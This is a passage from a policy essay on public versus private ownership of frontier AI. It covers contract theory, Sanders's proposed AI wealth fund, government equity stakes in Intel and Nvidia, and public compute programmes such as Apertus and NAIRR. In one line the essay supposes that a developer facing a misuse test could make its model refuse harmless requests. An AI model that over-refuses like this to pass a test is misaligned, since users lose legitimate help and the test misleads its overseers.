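American hospitals show a similar trade-off. In *The Impact of Privatization* (2023), Duggan, Gupta and colleagues studied 258 public hospitals that private operators took over between 2000 and 2018. The new operators cut staff, raised prices and favoured more profitable patients. The researchers estimate that the takeovers led to about 920 more deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 for each extra death. According to the University of Oxford's *New study links hospital privatisation to worse patient care*, Benjamin Goodair and Aaron Reeves reviewed studies of hospital privatisation in eight countries, none of which found unequivocally positive effects on patients' health.

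Other evidence shows no clear difference or favours private provision. *Comparing public and private providers*, a survey of European hospital research, cites an overview of nine earlier reviews that found no clear difference between for-profit and public providers. A study by Bergman and colleagues, summarised by Healthcare Economist, found that opening Swedish elderly care to private firms reduced mortality. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that choice may explain why the results for elderly care and ambulances differ. Families can compare care homes and avoid a bad one, whereas someone having a heart attack takes whichever ambulance arrives.

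### Speed as the saving, safety as the quality

For a frontier model, the cost saving could be the months a developer gains by shortening its tests or moving computing power from safety research to training. The quality that no contract covers would be safety in situations that nobody thought to test. k would measure how much safety the developer loses for each month it gains. Nobody has measured k for frontier AI, and people who disagree about public ownership may be disagreeing about its size.

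Hart and colleagues thought governments should buy weapons from private firms, because a contract can specify what a weapon must do and private suppliers have more reason to improve it. But they thought armed forces, and above all nuclear weapons, should stay public. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once, but it might have to wait for a private army to break its contract, and by then it could be too late. A frontier model resembles a weapon when the buyer can test it against a list of tasks, but it is more like an army when it acts on its own for days in circumstances the list does not cover.

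Innovation also matters more in AI than in prisons or ambulances, which favours private ownership. But managers would be harder to replace, which favours public ownership. A state AI project would depend on its researchers, as Los Alamos does, so λ would be close to 1. With λ = 1, public ownership in the example overtakes private ownership at a k of about 1.3 instead of 2.5, because managers the government cannot replace can bargain for a larger reward and so work harder on quality.

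*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* questions this use of λ. It argues that public managers have weak incentives because they lack control and because governments are more willing to cover their losses, not because the managers are easy to replace. If that is right, a state laboratory could be sluggish even if its scientists were irreplaceable.

### If the government does not act for the public

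The basic model assumes that the government wants exactly what society wants. Hart and colleagues relaxed this assumption by adding corruption and patronage. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because he can sell a prison cheaply and take a bribe from the buyer, who expects to earn half the gains from running it. A public warden would pay no bribe for her job, since the government could replace her before she had signed a contract. Patronage has the opposite effect, because a politician who wants the votes of public-sector workers keeps too many services in house and may employ too many people in them.

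Private contracting can lead to corruption. According to Mukherjee, a private prison company paid two judges more than $2.6 million to lengthen sentences and send young offenders to its facility. The head of Mississippi's prison system was sentenced to nearly 20 years for taking bribes to promote private contracting.

For AI, patronage is probably a smaller problem than corruption, since the laboratories employ few voters, while contracts worth billions create many opportunities for bribes and campaign contributions. By this logic, corruption counts against private contracts. But the corrupt politician in the paper wants only money. The paper does not cover a politician who wants to stay in power and might prefer to keep in state hands a model he could use to watch his opponents. Many critics of the state also hold that officials have interests of their own even when nobody bribes them.

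The public would need to see what officials do in order to judge how far to trust them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. Only companies that chose to take part would know the details. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the tests served public safety, the companies or the administration.

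### Rivals and bystanders

The model also has a single supplier. Hart and colleagues accept that competition usually strengthens the case for private ownership. In their extreme example, customers buy directly, can judge quality and have many suppliers to choose from. A company that cuts quality must then charge less, so it bears the harm itself, and private supply reaches the best possible outcome.

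Something similar may happen with everyday AI faults. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. An agency whose chatbot does so loses customers, and competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. But the provider may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. The model leaves out catastrophic risks.

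*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each laboratory gains the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own part of the danger, and adding laboratories makes each one race harder. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate real risk.

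The two models differ mainly in who is harmed. A traveller can leave an agency that gave her bad advice, but someone whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack probably never chose the model the attacker used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms fall on third parties and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

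Hart and colleagues assume that the government represents everyone the service affects, but a government that owned a laboratory might ignore harm to foreigners or future generations. In the example with k = 3.5, a government that ignored the harm would reduce the public manager's result only from 1.78 to 1.75. That is still better than the private owner's result of zero, but only because the public manager has so little reason to cut costs. A government that pushed its project hard to beat a rival country would lose much of this protection.

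### What audits can put into a contract

If outside auditors can measure safety, a contract can require it and the case for public ownership weakens. Some testing of this kind has begun. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a Commerce Department centre early access to new models for national security checks, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. The companies that signed the White House accord in September also promised to hire outside auditors, but the accord sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

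Prison contracts had a similar weakness. The American Correctional Association accredits prisons, but most of its 463 standards for adult institutions required a written policy without saying what it should contain. Auditors under the accord similarly check whether a company's own controls work as the company intended.

Someone also has to act on what inspectors find. In 1995 a riot broke out at a private immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey. The immigration service later found that the operator had not trained its guards as the contract required and had told them not to share information with officials on the site. Hart and colleagues note that the service had not done all it could to enforce the contract.

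Measuring more can also distort behaviour. Tyrefors and Knutsson (2020) doubted that Stockholm could solve its ambulance problem by writing mortality into the contracts, because crews might avoid fines by taking people to hospital unnecessarily, which would overload emergency departments. They also thought more detailed contracts might remove the savings that made private operators attractive. IFN's *Procure Better* describes a project in which Tyrefors examines whether stricter requirements in Stockholm can overcome the low quality. An AI developer under pressure to pass a misuse test could likewise make its model refuse harmless requests.

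Gan expects the accord's audits to have little effect on the race, because each laboratory could still choose its speed. Even if every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the share in his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. His common rule works better because it limits the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable.

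Such a limit might be easier to write down than safety itself. Hart and colleagues assume that a contract cannot specify effort to cut costs, but officials can count chips. In the example with k = 3.5, a rule that held the private owner to the best level of cost-cutting would raise the net gain from 0 to about 3.06, compared with the public manager's 1.78, so private ownership would be better even though cost-cutting was very harmful. But inspectors would also need the data centres' records to see how much of the work was research, and every competing laboratory would have to accept the same limit.

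## Public shareholdings in AI companies

Hart and colleagues compared a government-owned prison with one owned by its manager. A company can have many owners, however, so a government can take some of its shares and leave private managers in charge. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and Sam Altman of OpenAI all spoke in favour of some version of this for the AI industry, but they disagree about how many shares the public should hold and whether those shares should carry votes.

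### What a share gives its holder

Shareholders earn money when a company pays dividends or when they sell their shares for more than they paid. Most shares also carry votes, which holders use to elect directors and approve mergers. A large holder can often put its own people on the board, where they see plans early and can vote against them. But a company can issue shares without votes, and a holder can promise not to use the votes it has.

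A public fund that owned 5 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion would hold $50 billion in shares, but if the company reinvested everything it earned, the fund would get no cash until it sold some of them. If one founder held a majority of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, the fund could not outvote him. The public would become richer if the company did well, but it would have very little control.

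### The Sanders bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, gave his reasons in a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026). AI models learned from books, songs, journalism and code that millions of people made, mostly without permission or payment, so he thinks everyone should benefit from the resulting wealth. He also wants the government to have votes and board seats so it can block decisions that hurt people. He adds that if AI earns trillions of dollars, the public's share could fund health care, education, housing and direct payments to households.

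The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the Senate on 18 June 2026, would impose a 50 percent tax that companies pay in new shares. Each company would issue enough to give the Treasury half of every class of its shares. If a company had 100 shares and its founder owned 20, it would issue another 100 to the Treasury, and the founder's stake would fall from 20 percent to 10. Founders often hold special shares with extra votes, and taking half of every class would halve their share of the votes too. If Meta's AI business kept Meta's present share structure, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61 percent to about 30.

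The tax would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models whose training took at least 10^25 calculations. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank that Matt Bruenig founded, estimates that the shares from Anthropic, OpenAI and a separated Google AI business would be worth a little over $1 trillion. Most of the fund would therefore probably come from companies that make chips or run data centres. Sanders's argument about books and songs does not fit these companies well, because Nvidia's chips, for example, were not trained on such works.

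Companies such as Google, which earn most of their money outside AI, would have to split off their AI business within 90 days. The new company could not lend to, own part of or share directors with any other kind of business, and no other kind of business could own shares in it. Read literally, this would force Microsoft to give up its stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI. Ninety days is very little time to separate AI models from the search engine and cloud service that use the same data centres.

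The bill would also tax shares that a company issued later, including those it gave to employees, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. For every new share a company sold, it would have to give the fund another. Anthropic expected to raise about $117 billion from its November 2026 share sale, and under the bill it would have had to give the fund roughly as many shares as it sold. This rule would keep the fund's half from shrinking every time a company raised money, but it would also make selling shares an expensive way to pay for computing power. Sanders may accept that, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

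### Who would vote the public's shares

The bill would create an Independent Commission for Democratic AI to vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares entitle it to. The president would nominate its seven members from lists that Senate and House leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms. They could not own shares in AI companies or work for one in the five years after leaving. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

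Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. This duty is much stronger than that of directors at a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

With half of the votes, the fund can block a proposal but cannot pass one if every other shareholder votes against it. In practice, many small shareholders never vote. If holders of three quarters of the private shares voted, the fund would have about 57 percent of the votes cast and could pass a proposal alone.

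The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of other commissions with similar protection while their lawsuits continued. Also, if one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, its leaders would write every list.

The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. This is a sensible safeguard, because a holder of half of every rival could otherwise run the industry as a cartel. But if the companies were racing, the rule would apparently also stop the commission from telling all the laboratories to pause together, which is the kind of slowdown they cannot lawfully agree on themselves. The commission could still vote to slow one laboratory while the others went ahead.

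### Where the money would come from

The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. But no payout may require the sale of shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, as Sanders told reporters when he released the text. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he admitted many AI firms are not yet profitable.

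Because companies pay the same dividend on every share of a class, they would have to pay about $700 billion in total to give the fund $350 billion on its half. That is nearly as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The companies could not pay that much and keep building at their present rate, so the $1,000 is better understood as a hope about later profits than as a first-year payment.

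The fund would receive its shares for free, so the Treasury would not lose money it had spent on them if their value fell. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the loss, but households that had come to rely on the payments would also lose. Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value between their October 2026 peak and 20 November.

By August the bill still had one sponsor, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and senators had not acted on it since sending it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Trump could also veto it. If it passed, owners would probably challenge it in court. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners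 when it takes their property but not when it taxes them, and owners would argue that a tax of half a company is in effect a taking.

### Why Bruenig's think tank calls these state-owned enterprises

The People's Policy Project defends Sanders's plan but thinks "sovereign wealth fund" is the wrong name for it. A sovereign wealth fund spreads its money over many assets to earn a return, whereas a state holds a large stake in a state-owned enterprise in order to steer it. The think tank argues that the bill would turn Anthropic, OpenAI and a separated Google AI business into partly state-owned enterprises.

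Norway separates financial investment from strategic ownership. Its sovereign wealth fund, which began with oil revenue and is now worth more than $2 trillion, invests abroad in thousands of companies and normally may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any of them. Separately, the state owns 67 percent of the energy company Equinor, about 54 percent of the telephone company Telenor and 34 percent of the bank DNB because it wants influence over them for strategic reasons. The American fund would hold half of each company in a single industry and could not sell its shares, so it would have great influence but hardly any protection against a slump in AI.

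Sanders's other model, the Alaska Permanent Fund, also differs from his plan. It invests the state's oil money in a diversified portfolio worth about $89 billion. Even so, its yearly payments to residents have not been steady. The payments listed in the bill fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, partly because the legislature now sets the amount.

Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports a different objection to both comparisons from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Norway and Alaska financed their funds with resources their governments already owned or controlled, but the US government does not own the AI companies. Sanders would answer that the public's writing is the resource. But particular people wrote those books and articles, and many still hold the copyright. The companies may owe somebody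 something, but Sanders's argument supports paying authors at least as well as it supports paying every citizen.

### OpenAI's 5 percent

In April 2026, before Sanders published his plan, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. It would hold assets across AI companies and could pay the returns directly to people, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (2026).

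In July the Financial Times reported a more specific offer, summarised in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). OpenAI and the other leading American developers would each put 5 percent of their shares into a vehicle like the Alaska fund. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The people who described the talks said they were at an early stage and that a deal might need an act of Congress. No report has said whether the shares would carry voting rights.

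According to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026), a 5 percent stake in Anthropic would have been worth $48.25 billion. If a fund held 5 percent of both OpenAI and Anthropic and paid out 5 percent of the value of those holdings each year, every American would get about $13 annually. Stakes in Google and Meta would add to that, but the plan would clearly still be more a gesture than an income. Sanders objects that it would also leave the public unable to refuse developments that could cause harm.

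Altman says the aim of offering the US government a stake in OpenAI is to share the gains from AI. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, suspect that AI billionaires welcome government ownership because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares. The timing gives this some support, since the offer became public days after officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But Altman first raised the idea in early 2025 (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*), so he did not think of it to get that model released.

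In October Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The plan sounds similar to the previous one, but the fund would be part of the company, which would decide who gets the money and would not have to disclose as much as a charitable foundation. The plan would give nobody outside Anthropic any ownership, so it is philanthropy rather than public ownership.

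Trump has not settled on a plan. His advisers disagreed about where any shares should go, according to Newsquawk's *US admin officials weighed how to structure government stakes*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. CoinGape reported that when TIME asked Trump in October whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might".

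### What the government already owns

The federal government holds shares in many companies further down the supply chain. The Cato Institute counted 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026), published in December. They include chipmakers, mining companies and builders of quantum computers, but no frontier developer. The arrangements vary widely. The government has a veto but no real financial stake in U.S. Steel, about 2 percent of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and options to buy shares in the mining company Lithium Americas.

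Intel is by far the largest holding. In August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later they agreed that the government would take 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. The money was federal support that Intel had been awarded but not yet received, mostly grants for building chip factories.

The U.S. government's stake in Intel is passive. It carries no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Intel's filing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the deal removed terms of an earlier $2.2 billion grant that had let the government reclaim money or share in profits.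 Removing them reduced the government's say over how Intel used public money.

The US government's stake in Intel has done very well as an investment so far. A Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in October valued it at about $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion. The Cato Institute argues in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the share price does not vindicate the purchase. Cato is right that a rising price cannot settle whether officials should buy shares, but the gain so far does count against the prediction that taxpayers would lose money on this purchase.

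### Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the White House influenced the choice of Nvidia's chief executive without owning any shares in the company. Jensen Huang, its founder, had resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. They are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. Huang has said he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and that he gave her no confidential information.

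On 17 November Nvidia's chairman told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump publicly called for Huang's return on the 20th, and he and Vice President JD Vance spoke to directors over the weekend. According to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, officials assured the board that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the government did not consider him a security risk. The board reinstated him on the 23rd, and the shares rose 31 percent that day. Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do," according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

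Trump may have exaggerated his part. CBS News found that directors had privately signalled before the weekend that they were serious about Huang's return. But the directors wanted to know how prosecutors and security officials would treat the company, and only the government could tell them. The government's influence came from its power to investigate and to control exports.

A week later Semafor reported that Trump had privately raised the idea of the government buying a stake in Nvidia, though not with the company. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that the government has no unpaid grants to convert into Nvidia shares, as it had with Intel, so it would need another way to pay. Trump said he would have "loved" a stake but worried about accusations of insider trading. He personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, which the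 White House says outside institutions manage.

### A regulator that profits from lax rules

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, support Bernie Sanders's aims but object to the government owning what it regulates. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion and the public fund's Nvidia shares doubled in value, they argue, the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They say Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, and they note that American public pension funds put returns first. They would rather tax AI companies and have public institutions build their own models.

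The government has a financial conflict of interest in regulating AI companies even if it owns no shares, because it taxes their profits. Suppose a safety rule cut a profitable company's earnings by $10 billion. At the federal rate of 21 percent, the Treasury would lose $2.1 billion in tax. If it also owned 5 percent of the company, its total loss would rise slightly, to about $2.5 billion, while owning half would nearly triple the loss, to about $6 billion. This calculation understates the effect of owning shares in developers that make no profit and pay little tax, since those shares may still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

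Norway is weak evidence against shares in particular, because it taxes oil profits at 78 percent and would depend on oil even if it sold its shares in Equinor. The tax on data centres' energy use that Nathan Sanders and Schneier favour would also raise more money as the number of data centres grew. But an industry-wide tax gives officials no reason to prefer one company to another. Owning part of Intel and none of its rival AMD gives them such a reason, which is why DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. Equal stakes in the leading laboratories would remove the bias among them but create one against start-ups and free open-weight models.

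The People's Policy Project replies that critics of state ownership contradict themselves by claiming that the state will regulate too little because it wants profit and too much because it does not. It argues that the outcome depends on what the officials in charge want, and gives the good examples of Equinor, which earns large profits, and the US Postal Service, which puts service first. But both complaints can be true, since one administration might relax a rule to raise the share price and the next might use its votes to punish a critic.

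### Another lever for a president

That possibility worries Dean Baker, a left-leaning economist whom the People's Policy Project quotes. He asks why any progressive would give more power over business to Trump, who, Baker says, uses the government to enrich his family and to make private companies suppress criticism. The think tank answers that the government owns no part of the broadcaster CBS, Baker's example. It adds that the administration shut off Anthropic's Fable model without owning a share of the company, and that Trump has done little with the enterprises the government does own. In his first term he stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer, from outsourcing some computing jobs.

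This shows that a president can control companies without shares, but shares could still add to that control. The think tank itself argues that they would add a good deal, because an owner can intervene quickly in a particular decision without waiting years for a new law or regulation. That speed would be just as useful to a president with bad intentions.

Ownership would also make such a president harder to stop in court. When officials punished Anthropic in February 2026, Judge Lin could examine their reasons and rule against them. Shareholders normally need no reason to vote out a director, so she would have had much less to examine if the government had owned shares and used its votes to replace Anthropic's board. Nvidia's directors could have refused Trump in November, at some risk to the company, but refusing would have been harder if his appointees had controlled half the votes for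 their seats. The Sanders bill puts a commission between the president and the shares, so it answers Baker only as far as the rule against dismissing commissioners holds.

### Shares without Congress

No such body oversees the present holdings. Congress approved the government's purchases of bank shares in the 2008 financial crisis, but the Trump administration bought its stakes without a vote, DeHaven told CBS News. Several agencies made the deals under different laws, and analysts quoted in the Wall Street Journal article call the legal authority for some of the structures untested. No single official manages the portfolio. Fortune reports that outsiders cannot look up the stakes in unlisted companies, such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, because those firms do not file with the stock-market regulator.

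*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes as a way for the public to influence powerful companies, but complains that public debate has played little or no part in Trump's investments. Lutnick defends the Intel deal by saying that taxpayers got a return, whereas earlier administrations gave money away. That is a fair point in favour of shares over grants, but it does not explain why Congress should not vote on them. Democrats say they will investigate the holdings when they take control in January.

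A law could resolve this objection, which is not about ownership itself. The Sanders bill would do so, and so would OpenAI's plan if Congress had to approve it.

### Stakes without votes

A government could answer Baker by giving up its votes, as the US government mostly did at Intel. A government without votes could not use its shares to replace a chief executive or direct research. The company would have little more to fear from it as an owner than from any other investor, though officials would keep all their other ways of applying pressure.

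Giving up votes would not reduce the conflict of interest, since a non-voting share rises in value just as much when rules are lax. It could even make the conflict harder to justify. A government with votes can use them to make a company safer, even if that lowers the value of its shares, but a passive owner gains only if the price goes up. The government must also decide when to buy and sell, and it often knows about new export rules before the market does, so the insider-trading problem that Trump raised about Nvidia would remain. The Sanders bill largely avoids this problem by not requiring sales, but this makes the fund depend on dividends.

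The lack of congressional approval matters as much for passive stakes as for voting ones, because the government acquires both with public money or by giving up public claims. Intel's grant conditions were part of a programme Congress had created, and officials gave up some of them in exchange for shares.

Passive stakes best suit someone who wants only the income. They should be small, spread across many companies and run by managers who have no part in regulating AI, which is close to how Norway runs its fund. Bernie Sanders wants the public to be able to refuse a dangerous development, which passive stakes would not allow. Anyone who shares that aim needs shareholder votes and must accept the risk Baker describes.

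## Publicly run models and compute

Besides holding shares in privately founded companies, a government can set up a public body that trains its own models or owns data centres where others train theirs. This body decides from the start what to build and has no private shareholders to outvote.

A public body can compete with private firms or replace them, and the US Postal Service does both. Federal law gives it a monopoly on delivering ordinary letters, with a few exceptions, while its parcel business competes with UPS and FedEx. Americans call a public service that competes with private ones a public option. The term became common in the health reform debate of 2009, when many Democrats wanted the government to offer an insurance plan alongside the private ones.

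### The proposal for AI

Nathan Sanders and Schneier want federal or state governments to set up AI models that public institutions develop and run under democratic control. Private companies would still compete, but they would have to match or beat the public model to win customers. For example, if a public model translated documents well, cost little to use and kept no record of what users typed, a company selling translation would have to translate better or at least match its price and privacy.

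The two made the first version of this argument in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, a June 2023 essay on Schneier on Security. They rejected the idea of the government licensing private models, because a licence would not let the public see how a company had trained its model or decide how it trained the next one. They did not trust nonprofits to do the job either, because donors and managers can change a nonprofit's aims without asking the public, which the two thought had happened at OpenAI. They conceded that public models might be worse and slower to improve, but thought wider access would be worth it.

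They also wrote that chips and cloud data centres could stay privately owned, which would make a public option cheaper. But a public model that runs in a rented data centre depends on the data centre's owner, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Free open-weight models weaken the case for publicly run models, because companies already have to offer something better than the free ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that a government can adapt an open-weight model for far less than it costs to train one from scratch, and still keep full control of its own copy. However, the developer seldom reveals everything about the training data and may stop publishing new models. A government that trains its own model knows what went into it and can be sure of a successor if it keeps paying.

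### Apertus

Switzerland has gone furthest with this idea. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published its weights, training data and code under a licence that allows commercial use.

They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest version took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 chips at once. Alps also runs weather and climate simulations, and preparing the training text slowed the shared storage for other scientists. When the team checked which websites had opted out of AI training, the volume of requests looked like an attack to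 internet providers.

The budget is small, with EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* listing an initial grant of more than 10 million chip-hours and 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes, plus donations and industry money. In the first phase, a steering committee made up mostly of professors, with no ministers, decided how to use the resources, and the two universities had equal votes, according to the Swiss AI Initiative.

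*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still limit the model's competitiveness. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also interpret images and sound. At its release, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told the news service of the supercomputing centre CSCS that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026).

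Schlag gave a different reason for the project in October, when the team was already training a larger version for release in 2027. He said access to foreign AI is not guaranteed. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* cites the June shutdown of Anthropic's models as the prominent example. That is a strong argument for a reasonably good model that no foreign government can switch off, even if it is not as good as the best American ones.

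### Public computing in the United States, Europe and India

Other governments mostly provide computing power and leave researchers and companies to build the models. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024 and has connected about 900 research teams and educators with chips, data and models (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it with more than 25 private-sector partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre in San Diego. NSF announced that it has also set aside $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs.

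NAIRR depends partly on donations. In 2025 the cloud company Voltage Park donated a million hours on H100 chips (Brooks, 2025). Congress has also not established NAIRR by statute. A bipartisan bill to do so had not passed when senators reintroduced it in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. A future administration could therefore close NAIRR more easily than an agency that Congress had created.

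The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. In 2024 the EU also gave it the task of setting up "AI factories", which open these machines to AI developers and offer start-ups and small firms free computing time. It had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", which companies and governments would pay for together.

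India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The government owns few of the mission's chips. It subsidizes private cloud companies that rent them out for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each. Sarvam AI, a private company, got the use of 4,096 chips to build a national language model. According to reports cited by Kalash, the government might take a small stake in Sarvam in return for its support.

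| Programme | Public money | Chips | Users | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | 20 million francs, plus time on Alps | 10,752 on Alps, shared with other science | Anyone may download it | ETH Zurich and EPFL |
| NAIRR (United States) | $35 million for operations; $100 million for regional hubs | No fixed stock; agencies and companies contribute time | About 900 research and teaching teams | National Science Foundation |
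| AI factories (EU) | About €10 billion for EuroHPC supercomputers and AI factories, 2021–2027 | About 24,000 at the largest site, Jülich in Germany | Researchers, start-ups, small firms | Board of the Commission, member countries and industry groups |
| Gigafactories (EU, planned) | €20 billion fund | About 100,000 at each site | Companies and researchers | Consortia of companies and public bodies |
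| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years | About 38,000, mostly private | Start-ups, researchers, public agencies | Ministry of Electronics and IT |

Nathan Sanders and Schneier distinguish public AI from what governments and technology companies call "sovereign AI", in which a country pays for domestic AI infrastructure. They object that sovereign AI uses public money without guaranteeing public control. The Indian programme fits that description fairly well, because Sarvam will decide what to build next unless the government's terms provide otherwise. Gigafactories may come to fit it too, depending on how the consortia divide the votes. Apertus does not, because public universities own the model and choose its next version.

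### The gap in scale

Public machines are much smaller than private ones. Alps draws about 7 megawatts, whereas the Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana can draw more than 1,000. In December 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, roughly 160 times as many as Alps has. With that many chips, it could have trained the largest Apertus model in about three and a half hours and used up Voltage Park's compute donation to American researchers in 35 minutes.

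The European gigafactories would narrow the gap but not close it. If each of their newer chips did the work of two or three H100s, one site would have 12 to 18 percent of the compute OpenAI was already using in 2025. The private companies will have grown a good deal by the time any site is ready.

The capability gap between public and private models most weakens the case for public models as a competitive baseline. A public model can put competitive pressure on a private company only where customers could use either for their work. They already can for translation and summaries, so a public option can put pressure on price, privacy and openness there. But no public body offers a model close to the best private ones at finding security flaws, the kind of ability behind most of the argument over control. Public models such as Apertus therefore put no competitive pressure on a company deciding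 whether to release a model with that ability.

Ellen Zegura, an NSF official, accepted in January 2026 that her agency will be "priced out of" the highest end of computing. According to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, she wants researchers to have the next level down, close enough that ideas that work there can be moved to the largest machines. This is a sensible aim for science policy because it lets independent researchers test ideas that companies ignore, but it does not change the companies' decisions.

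In Gan's model of racing laboratories, each additional competitor makes the others hurry more. A public laboratory at the frontier would have the same effect unless its directors had orders to wait, in which case it would soon fall behind and lose its influence on private prices. Governments that want a baseline therefore need a different institution from governments that want a slowdown, and a slowdown requires rules that bind everyone.

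### Converting failed companies into national laboratories

A government could reach the frontier quickly by taking over a company that is already there. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes this only if the companies fail financially. Schneier and Sanders think failure is quite possible because frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, the leading models are similar, and Chinese rivals give away models that are nearly as good. They argue that if investors gave up on the companies, the government should keep the companies' expertise for the public.

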